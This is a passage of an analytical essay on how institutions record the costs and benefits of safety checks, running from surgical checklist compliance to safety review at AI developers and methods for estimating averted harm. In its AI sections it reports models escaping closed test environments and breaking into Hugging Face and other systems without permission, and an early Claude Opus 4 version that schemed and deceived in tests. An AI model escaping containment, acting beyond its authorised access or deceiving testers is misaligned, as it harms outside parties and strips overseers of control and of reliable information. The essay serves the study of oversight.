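Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, didn't believe that figure, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Because the hospitals supplied the figures themselves, no one can tell whether Urbach and colleagues measured the effect of using the checklist or mostly the effect of filling in the form.

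In Copenhagen, Møller and colleagues compared video recordings of 45 operations with the electronic records of the same operations. Staff had completed 89 percent of the checklist's items according to the records, but 47 percent according to the video.

| Item | Completed in the record | Completed on video |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity (time-out) | 100% | 100% |
| Need for antibiotics | 69% | 11% |
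| Risk of heavy blood loss | 69% | 4% |
| Team members introduce themselves | 96% | 7% |
| Equipment problems (sign-out) | 95% | 8% |

Some of this gap comes from strict scoring. Møller and colleagues credited an item only if someone said it aloud during the right pause. Surgical teams counted instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify as part of the sign-out. Anaesthetic staff also checked their equipment without announcing it. So 47 percent understates the protection patients got, though the rest of the team learns nothing from a silent check.

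Strict scoring can't explain every discrepancy, however. Nine operations had no sign-out on video, but the record lacked one for only three. The nurse recorded that all essential scans were on display for 31 of the 45 operations, and left that item and several of the anaesthetic items blank for the other 14. Yet someone mentioned the scans in only one operation. These entries seem to reflect how each nurse filled in the form more than what the team did.

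Forty-five operations in a single theatre can't represent hospitals in general, but studies elsewhere have found similar gaps. Colorado hospitals had described the checklist as standard practice. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) sent trained observers to watch 854 operations at ten hospitals and found that staff often didn't fully follow the checklist. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* reports that the form was in the patient's chart for 93 percent of operations, but staff had filled in every item on only 22 percent.

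A checklist box that staff nearly always tick can be worse than no box, because it reassures managers that the check is working. Hospitals also can't measure how attentively staff do the check, so counting ticks encourages the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which people shift their effort towards whatever is measured. But counting completed checklists doesn't always make them less useful. Scottish hospitals displayed charts of checklist use in every theatre suite, and deaths fell there. Counting may have done no harm in Scotland because staff were also trained in how to do the check.

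### Why do staff skip items?

There are several explanations besides lack of time. In Copenhagen, the checklist appeared only on a computer screen, and only the theatre nurses could tick it off, so the rest of the team had to remember what was on it. Gynaecologists took part in the sign-in in only 2 of the 45 operations. Møller and colleagues note from earlier research that staff resistance, mostly from surgeons, is one of the most common obstacles, and that professional groups receive different amounts of training. They also stress that staff need to feel safe pointing out a problem. A junior nurse may tick the box to avoid interrupting a senior surgeon.

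Checklist use also varies with workload. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found that staff were less likely to use the checklist at night. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled it in for 38 percent of emergency operations. In Copenhagen, teams completed about 3 percentage points more of the checklist for each extra hour of surgery, perhaps because they were less rushed or took long operations more seriously.

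The Copenhagen teams skipped a fifth of the sign-outs but never skipped a sign-in or time-out entirely. This suggests that pressure to start on time isn't the main cause, since it should mostly lead staff to skip the two steps that come before the first incision. The sign-out affects neither the start time of that operation nor the turnover time as AORN defines it. A more ordinary explanation is that nothing prompts the sign-out. The first incision forces a decision about the time-out, but no similar event occurs at the end, when people are already leaving. Time pressure may still contribute, because a slow sign-out can make the next patient late.

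These studies also don't show that teams have become less thorough with the checklist over time. To show that, researchers would have to observe the same operating theatre for several years and find that the pauses became shorter or covered less. Møller and colleagues filmed for only about two months, more than a decade after the WHO launched the checklist. The teams they filmed may have once completed it fully and then become less thorough, or they may never have completed it fully.

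None of these studies isolates the effect of reporting. The Ontario mandate introduced the checklist and public reporting at the same time, and Van Winkle and colleagues examined the delay codes without observing how staff responded to them. A good test would be to film time-outs at a hospital before and after it moved its official start time from the patient's arrival to the first cut, and also at a similar hospital that kept the old definition. If time-outs got shorter only at the hospital that changed its definition, the change in how it recorded start times would be the likely cause.

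### Requirements worth cutting

Some of the paperwork around the checklist was probably worth cutting. Until 2017, surgery centres that treated Medicare patients had to report whether they used a safe surgery checklist. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, then dropped the measure because of "high and unvarying performance" (Bhatia, 2017, *CY 2018 OPPS/ASC Final Rule*). It dropped the matching measure for hospital outpatients at the same time, according to *CMS finalizes outpatient PPS, ASC payment system, quality reporting changes for 2018* (Mathias, 2017). CMS (2017) listed the cut for surgery centres among its efforts to reduce regulatory burden.

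Scores that are nearly the same everywhere can't help anyone tell a careful centre from a careless one, so dropping them looks like a justified simplification. The agency removed only the report about the checklist. It kept a measure of operations on the wrong patient or site, and decided to start counting unplanned hospital visits within seven days of orthopaedic and urological procedures. Both measures come closer to recording harm. But the Copenhagen recordings show that uniformly high scores were never good evidence that teams were doing the check properly.

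The Joint Commission has made much larger cuts. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul* reports that the commission removed 714 requirements for hospitals, after cutting 400 in 2023. The commission's president, Jonathan Perlin, said the new model "removes standards whose time has passed" and lets clinicians concentrate on care. The commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, still require hospitals to verify the patient and procedure before surgery, mark the site where there could be confusion, and hold a time-out. OR Manager (2025) reports that the goals contain no new requirements.

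Under the goals, hospitals have to measure how quickly patients move through areas such as operating theatres, set targets, and act when they miss them. For the time-out, they have to document only that it happened, and they don't have to record for each patient that they used the list of required documents and equipment. The required reporting still covers more than costs, because the section on patient flow also requires hospitals to measure safety in those areas, and the safety programme has to cover near misses and "good catches". But a hospital could satisfy the rules on the time-out without ever learning whether the time-out had caught an error.

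Checklists can also be too long. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* argues that they should be short and leave out steps that people seldom forget, and that hospitals should measure the effects after introducing one. The Copenhagen list had grown to 28 items. Staff confirmed in every operation that the anaesthetic team was present, but they would surely have noticed its absence anyway, so dropping that item would probably do no harm. The question about antibiotics is harder, because staff asked it aloud in only 5 of the 45 operations. The hospital could reasonably drop it too if the drug charts show that patients got their antibiotics on time regardless. Otherwise, the hospital should keep it and make sure someone asks.

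## What do AI developers record about safety review, and has review been weakened?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as *frontier models*, still write most of their own rules, whereas outside bodies write most of the rules for drug approval and surgery. Leading examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests whether it can do dangerous things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It may also let outside groups run tests. Staff publish the results in a safety report, often called a system card, and executives decide whether to release the model, change it or hold it back. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a separate group of staff looks for weaknesses in a risk assessment, and then the chief executive and an official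 called the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether it is good enough.

An AI developer that reviews its own model also bears the cost of any delay. A drug company that wants a faster decision can complain about the FDA, but an AI developer's reviewers may report to the people who want a quick answer.

### The cost of OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a different, then-unreleased model. OpenAI's internal safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune (2026).

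Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run and a significant share of the other work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI said tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the *inference* it monitors, which is the computing a trained model does to produce answers.

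The 20 percent overhead is relative to the computing used by the monitored work, not to all of OpenAI's computing. If the monitored work took up 40 percent of the company's computing, the monitoring would add only 8 percent to the total. OpenAI didn't give the actual share, and it said the overhead varies a lot between tasks.

OpenAI didn't quantify the harm that the pause or the monitoring prevented, though its statement explained the danger at length and defended the expense. But a figure is easier to repeat than an explanation. Constantin (2026) put the figure of about 20% in the headline of *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Liu (2026) also repeated it in *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, and remarked that safety isn't free.

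The phrase "great cost" also does not specify who bore the cost. OpenAI said it was moving safety research to the new secure systems before other work, which implies that the restrictions had delayed some safety research too. If that research would have prevented harm, part of the cost was a loss of safety, which neither a count of days nor a percentage of computing would show.

Anthropic has disclosed less about its costs. In a post explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but gave no figure. In November 2026 a spokesperson said that, to improve security, the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

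### What do they disclose about harm?

AI developers publish much more about danger than about delay, unlike the FDA in its reports on deadlines. But most of what they publish is about harms that happened or might still happen.

OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic's models also got into systems without permission during tests, after staff accidentally left them with internet access. According to Liu, Anthropic disclosed three such cases in July, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online during a routine test.

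All of these incidents happened during testing, so comparing only the harm a review prevents with the delay it causes leaves out the harm that testing can cause. Testers have to let a model try to hack to find out whether it can, and a careless test can hurt someone outside the company. A longer review is safer only if the tests are well contained.

Both companies also publish reports on customers they have banned for fraud, hacking or propaganda. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Banning those accounts probably prevented some further attacks, though the hackers may have switched to another company's model. Because the bans came after release, they provide little evidence of how well the earlier review worked.

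Faults that testers find before release are better evidence of averted harm. Anthropic disclosed in its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 that an outside group, Apollo Research, had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so readily in tests. Anthropic released a later version after working on the problem. The public can see that a reviewer objected and that the product then changed. No one can say how much damage the early version would have done, or whether Anthropic would have fixed the problem without Apollo's advice.

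| What the companies publish | What it measures | Does it count averted harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause, share of computing spent on monitoring | Cost of safeguards | No |
| Incidents during testing or use | Harms that safeguards missed or that tests caused | No |
| Banned accounts | Misuse that the company stopped after release | Partly, since some users may have gone elsewhere |
| Faults found before release | Problems that the company had a chance to fix | Partly, since the harm they would have caused is unknown |
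| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Danger that remains despite the safeguards | No |

Anthropic's 2026 policy requires a new kind of document, the *Risk Report*, every three to six months. Each report must discuss how well the company's safeguards work, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the models' benefits justify it. The policy does not require an estimate of the harm expected without review, which readers would also need to work out how much harm a review had averted.

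### Does any rule require figures on delay?

No known company rule requires staff to report the delays that safety review causes but not the harm it prevents. Anthropic's policy requires neither. The evidence of one-sided reporting at AI developers therefore comes from practice, mainly OpenAI's choice of figures in August 2026. Managers may well receive regular reports on how long each review has delayed a launch, but this is inferred from what managers of most products receive.

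California, New York and the European Union now also require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents to it, usually within 15 days. Most incidents the law defines as critical involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so a company that catches a fault early usually has no such incident to report.

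The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Neither the Californian nor the European rules require developers to report how many days a review delayed a launch or how much harm it averted. The required reports are closer to a record of risks and failures than to a record of costs alone.

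The federal scheme is lighter. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order inviting developers to let national security agencies examine a model for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the scheme is voluntary and that the order creates no licence, compulsory test or power to block a release. The summary describes deadlines for federal agencies to improve their cybersecurity, but no duty on developers to report what a review cost or what problems it found. The tests used to decide which models the scheme covers are classified.

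No 90-day review had ever been in force, so shortening the window in a draft did not weaken existing review. Whether 30 days is enough depends on what the agencies can find in that time, which outsiders may never learn. In August 2026, Axios reported that the government had still not published details of the process.

### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

The evidence that developers have weakened their safety reviews includes reports of shorter testing. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, told the paper that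 testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, had resigned in May 2024 with a similar complaint. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, which could fully answer the concern that shorter reviews are weaker. In the main example of the review-depth model, the best review took 30 days and left $10 million of expected harm. If better tools let the reviewer find problems twice as fast, the best review would take about 18 days and leave $5 million. But if the reviewer stopped after 18 days without better tools, more than $30 million would remain.

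In both cases, someone outside the company sees a review shrink from 30 days to 18. OpenAI could have shown which case applied by running the short and long tests on the same model and publishing what each found. Without that comparison, the reports are good evidence that tests got shorter but only moderate evidence that they got worse. The tester's remark about GPT-4 suggests that some dangers take people time to find, though automated tests might now find them sooner.

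### What changed in Anthropic's policy?

Anthropic publishes a list of the changes it makes to its safety policy, with its reasons. Most organisations in this field give outsiders much less information. The table shows the main changes that loosened the policy between 2023 and February 2026.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Allow six months of improvements to a model between full tests, up from three | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
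| October 2024 | Drop several fixed rules for testing, such as a sixfold safety margin | Specific methods go out of date |
| March 2025 | Stop promising to define the tests for the next level of danger in advance | Dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Stop requiring security against sophisticated insiders at the current level | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger is misuse by many users |
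| February 2026 | Drop the promise to pause whatever rivals do | If careful developers stop, careless ones set the pace |

Anthropic also made the policy stricter in places. In 2024 it added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, and in 2025 it added another for models that could help a state develop weapons. The 2026 version added the Risk Reports. It also added outside review for the most capable models if the company has removed important information from the published report.

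The change to the testing schedule could be a justified simplification, because a team that has to repeat its tests every three months may never have time to improve them. This argument is plausible but unproven, since Anthropic published no comparison of what testing caught under each schedule.

The May 2025 change is harder to judge because of its timing. Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month it first applied the standard to some of its models. Perhaps the company examined each requirement closely only when it was about to implement it, and found one that did little good. Or perhaps it couldn't meet the requirement in time. Its stated reason is at least relevant, because it concerns how much harm the requirement would prevent.

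### The promise to pause

The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, confirms this but stresses that the company did not lower any existing safeguard.

Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay. It will hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over every competitor and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also do this if every competitor with a highly capable model can make that case and Anthropic hasn't yet matched their safety measures. Neither promise applies in a close race where at least one rival can't make that case, which is when the temptation to cut a review short would be greatest.

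Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on all developers, so a careful company that stops alone may lose its influence and leave the field to companies with weaker protections. It doesn't deny that a pause would prevent some harm. The argument is serious, and the harm that one company's pause averts does depend on what the others do. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it dropped the commitment because of a forecast.

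This is the closest of these changes to erosion, because Anthropic offered no evidence that the promise was no longer needed. But unlike the chemical plant, which made its cuts quietly, Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, and nobody justified it by pointing to years without accidents.

Critics objected mainly to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company was abandoning many of its commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes at Anthropic, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments. According to Semafor, a board member defended the more flexible approach as better than tying the company "to the mast".

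Competition is the reason Anthropic stresses most, but the difficulty of measuring harm also played a part. Anthropic had hoped that governments and other companies would be persuaded to act together if a model crossed a danger threshold, but it couldn't determine from its tests whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons risk, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but it admits that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking others to do the same.

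A company that can't show how much harm a safeguard prevents has trouble persuading its rivals to adopt it, and then finds it too expensive to be the only one using it. This can happen even without a one-sided report.

Anthropic has replaced some of its old commitments with targets that it calls "not hard commitments". It publishes these in a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* and grades its own progress. About once a year, an outside party will check whether the company followed its main procedures. The policy excludes results from this check, so the outside party could find every form complete without learning whether a review had caught anything. Hospitals that count completed checklists have the same problem. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

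### Is the pause evidence against erosion?

OpenAI's pause on its Astra model is the best evidence that safety rules still constrain a leading developer. The company wrote a rule in 2023, when abilities like Astra's were hypothetical, and slowed down when the rule applied. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company voluntarily told the White House it would delay the release.

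OpenAI paused at a time when doing so was expensive, which suggests that it cared about more than speed. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue rose 18 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Investors were disappointed because Anthropic's second-quarter revenue had passed $11.5 billion. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause unnecessary.

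There are also reasons for doubt. Outsiders can't check what OpenAI did during the two weeks. Liu describes some online commenters who suspected marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework while applying it. The company spoke of going beyond the old rules, but the rewrite could also loosen them.

The delay to Astra was short. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI had launched it by 11 September, five weeks after the first warning. That may have been plenty of time if engineers used it to fix the security problems they had found. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that the length of a pause matters less than whether it gives a company enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety. She seems right, but to apply her test,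 we need to know the standard and see the results.

OpenAI halted training, evaluation and some other uses of its most capable models again from 20 September, after one of them got out of a closed environment and reached the internet. This is according to *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) from SnipVote, which carries AI-written summaries of news stories. The second halt suggests that the first had not fixed everything, and that the company was willing to stop more than once.

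Neither halt is much evidence of what happens when there has been no recent incident, however. Both followed a visible failure, and organisations often tighten their checks after a scare, as California did with its levees after Hurricane Katrina. Before July, OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every training and test run in which models used tools. That gap may have existed from the beginning, so it doesn't show that anyone had weakened the monitoring. Weakening would come later, if several years passed without an incident and the monitoring overhead were still 20 percent.

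### A resignation over care

On 3 October 2026 David Robinson published an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years at the company, he had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and does not take the care he thinks is needed.

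Robinson objected to what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He wanted methods closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices.

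OpenAI answered that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The two halts support the second claim, but the first is harder to accept because models had escaped from test environments more than once.

Robinson complains that reviews are not careful enough, which is different from saying that they have got worse. A review can become inadequate without getting shorter if the models become more dangerous. In the review-depth model, if the harm that a plan threatens rises from $200 million to $2 billion, the best review takes 53 days instead of 30 and costs society $63 million in delay and remaining harm. A reviewer who still took 30 days would record the same careful review as before, but would leave $100 million of expected harm, for a total cost of $130 million including delay.

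Safety review at the AI companies has probably fallen behind their models more than it has eroded. The companies' safety reports and lists of safeguards have grown since 2023, but so have their models' abilities. Reuters summarises Robinson as warning that these abilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of how to make models act on human goals. Similarly, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

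Departures like Robinson's may also weaken reviews, because the staff who leave over safety are presumably those who felt most responsible for preventing harm. Axios lists four other senior people in safety or ethics who had left OpenAI by August, including the head of safety systems. But the threat of resignations also gives executives a reason to be careful. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused.

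### Models that never reach a release review

By November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to release their strongest models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions. Many employees believed the companies could not safely release these models, which were far more powerful than those on sale. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, others wanted to stop training new ones, and several feared executives would put profit first.

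If a company keeps a valuable product off the market over safety, its safety review is more than a formality. The reports don't show how many models the companies have withheld or for how long, and worried staff are more likely than others to talk to a journalist. But both companies broadly confirmed the reports. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

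A release review held only before a public launch also does not cover models that stay inside the company, although staff may use them every day. The models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Some rules have started to address the risks of models used inside the company. Anthropic's February 2026 policy requires its Risk Reports to cover internal models that pose significant extra risks, including any that the company uses for large-scale research without human direction. The company must publish a discussion of the risk within 30 days of finding that an internal model meets this description. California's summaries of risks from internal use serve a similar purpose. Both leave the assessment to the company, and 30 days is a long time for a model that is already in use.

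Statistics on release reviews could look better even as a developer stopped reviewing its most dangerous models. Suppose a developer reviews ten models a year and finds serious faults in two. If it then keeps its three most dangerous models for internal use, it might review seven models, find no serious faults, and finish each review sooner. Its models would appear to have become safer and its reviewers more efficient.

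### Competition, money and better tools

A review may have become too short because delay costs the company more than it costs society, rather than because records are one-sided. During a delay, some customers buy much the same product from a rival, so the company loses the sale but the customers still get most of the benefit. In the review-depth model, suppose a day of delay costs society $1 million and the company $4 million. A company that accepted responsibility for all of the $200 million of possible harm would still stop its review after 16 days instead of 30.

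A reviewer who answers for all of the delay but only a quarter of the harm would carry out exactly the same review. We can't tell from the length of the review whether this is happening, and a complete record of averted harm would correct the problem only if it is.

The direct evidence points mostly to competition as the cause. Anthropic cited competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, and an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Nobody at either company has publicly blamed a shorter review on a lack of figures for averted harm. The closest statement is Anthropic's admission that its uncertain test results made a weak case to others.

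Both companies also faced financial pressure in the summer of 2026. They were preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI's investors wanted faster growth. Computing power was scarce too. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan in September. A monitoring system that uses computing power is harder to defend when managers are turning customers away. Reporting only the cost could do damage in that situation, because managers would have the 20 percent figure but no measure of the monitoring's benefits to weigh against it. There is no sign so far that OpenAI has cut the monitoring for this reason.

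OpenAI paused while Anthropic carried on, so competition doesn't decide everything. The pause came after OpenAI's models had attacked another company, so fear of blame for a visible harm may have outweighed fear of falling behind. Fear of blame also seems to drive caution at the FDA, but AI developers face a commercial loss as well, which drug reviewers don't.

A joint slowdown would help show whether safety reviews are kept short mainly by competition or by the lack of a record of the harm they avert. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting, though Siddiqui notes that they might struggle to agree. If they did agree, a day of delay would put each company at much less of a disadvantage. If reviews then became longer and found more faults, that would suggest competition had been the main obstacle.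 If they stayed short and managers still asked only how many days each one had taken, the missing record would be a better explanation.

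## Can averted harms be counted, and what would a fair report contain?

An institution can record averted harm only if someone can estimate it. In a few settings, researchers have estimated quite well how much harm a procedure averts on average, but they can rarely say which of the stopped actions would have hurt someone.

### What a stopped action would have done

Suppose a judge decides whether to release 100 people before trial. The judge releases 70, and 7 of them fail to return to court. The other 30 stay in jail, so nobody finds out whether they would have come back. If the judge is good at spotting risk, perhaps 15 of the 30 would have failed to return. If the judge is guessing, about 3 would have, the same one in ten as among the people released. The court's records are identical in the two cases.

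Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. A label is a recorded outcome, and the decision that researchers want to study also determines which outcomes they can record. Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a decision system come from the system itself.

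Without further evidence, no one can give more than a range for the number of harms averted. The ethics board in the earlier example stopped 45 proposals, so it averted between 0 and 45 harms. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar result for decisions like bail, where the data may only narrow the answer to a range because a judge may know things that the records leave out.

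An assumption can narrow the range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that treated a case as bad if several decision-makers consistently rejected it. Overseers would like this assumption, but reviewers with the same training can all make the same mistake. Claims about individuals are even harder to support. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that data alone can't establish what a particular jailed person would have done if released.

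### Comparisons with and without the check

The cleanest way to measure averted harm is to assign checks at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety regulator had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a committee of the House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on sales, wages or employment.

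If the inspected workplaces would otherwise have had 1,000 injuries, a 9 percent fall means the inspections averted about 90. A report can include that estimate even though no one can identify the workers who were spared.

An organisation that wants everyone to have the check can introduce it in stages, in random order, as two Norwegian hospitals did with the surgical checklist. A check that is already in place everywhere is much harder to test this way, because someone would have to suspend it. A drug regulator, for example, is unlikely to approve a random sample of the drugs it thinks are dangerous. One trial's result may also not apply elsewhere. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a later trial of a federal programme that targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, where an inspection could easily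 achieve more or less than it did in California.

Researchers can also compare places that have a check with places that lack it. Such a comparison showed what thalidomide would have done to American babies. Countries still disagree about drugs. *New drug submissions in Canada* reports that the maker of the migraine drug lasmiditan withdrew its Canadian application after it couldn't agree with the regulator about the drug's effects on the heart and blood vessels. The FDA had approved the drug in 2019, so the experience of American patients is evidence about the harms Canadians avoided or the benefits they missed.

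This method is difficult to apply because countries differ in many ways besides their regulators, and because regulators may not disclose the problems they find. Canada's regulator approved 257 of the 272 new drugs it considered from December 2015 to the end of 2022. In 11 cases, the company withdrew its application after the regulator found faults in the data, and the regulator generally published few or no details of these cases.

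Some offices could estimate averted harms from their own files by comparing strict and lenient reviewers. Suppose an office gives 1,000 randomly chosen proposals to a lenient reviewer, who passes 950, and another 1,000 to a strict one, who passes 900. Eight of the lenient reviewer's approvals lead to harm, compared with five of the strict reviewer's. The strict reviewer has stopped 50 more proposals and averted about three more harms, or one for every 17 extra stops. Researchers have used the same method to compare strict and lenient detention practices. It costs little, but it measures only the effect of stricter review, not what would happen if the office had no reviewers.

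### How many cases does a comparison need?

In the eight-city checklist study, deaths fell from 1.5 percent to 0.8 percent. The number of patients needed in each group to detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With p₁ at 0.015 and p₂ at 0.008, n is about 3,600.

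| Risk without the check | Risk with the check | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.8% | 3,600 |
| 0.15% | 0.08% | 37,000 |
| 0.015% | 0.008% | 370,000 |

To detect the same proportional fall in a harm that is ten times rarer, a study needs about ten times as many people. Smaller effects also require larger studies. To detect the fall in deaths reported from Ontario, from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a study would need about 290,000 operations in each group. The Ontario study had fewer than 110,000 in each, so it was likely to miss a fall of that size even if the checklist had caused one.

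AI developers release far too few models for a trial to measure how many serious incidents safety review prevents. Suppose that review cuts the chance that a release leads to a serious incident from 2 percent to 1 percent. A trial would need about 2,300 releases with review and 2,300 without to detect the difference. A developer that released ten models a year would need more than 460 years to complete it.

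### Planting known faults

A tester can avoid the selective labels problem by planting known faults in the material under review and checking whether the reviewers catch them. In 2015, news organisations reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried fake bombs or weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

A catch rate becomes an estimate of averted harm once it is combined with the harms that got through. If a procedure catches a share p of the harmful actions, then

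harms averted = harms missed × p / (1 − p)

Suppose someone slips 40 mock proposals with dangerous flaws into the ethics board's pile and the board stops 30 of them, or 75 percent. The board's 5 known failures should then be about a quarter of the harmful proposals it received, which means it stopped about 15 others. The useless board filed the same annual record but stops only 4 or 5 percent of whatever it reads, so it would catch about 2 of the 40 mock proposals, and its estimate of averted harm would be close to zero.

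The estimate is still rough. With 30 catches in 40 attempts, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 86 percent, so the number of harms averted could be between about 7 and 30. But testing with planted faults takes far fewer cases than comparing accidents. About 55 planted faults for each version of a procedure are enough to tell a catch rate of 75 percent from one of 50 percent. An AI developer that had shortened its tests could compare the old and new versions this way within one release.

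The main weakness is that planted faults may not resemble real ones. The airport testers presumably knew more about screening than most passengers do, so their success is weak evidence of how often screeners find a pocketknife that someone forgot to unpack. Testers also can't plant kinds of faults nobody has thought of. Reviewers who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual, and time spent on mock cases delays real ones.

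### Aviation's confidential reports

People who work with a dangerous system see many errors that someone catches in time. In the United States, aviation workers can report these errors to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting to an agency that isn't a regulator. That agency is NASA, to which the Federal Aviation Administration, the airline regulator, handed the whole system. NASA can promise anonymity and offer some protection from liability, so pilots have less to fear from admitting a mistake.

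An agency's incentives also depend on which agency is chosen. Wei and Heim note that a regulator may avoid asking for reports because a large number of them could make it look bad.

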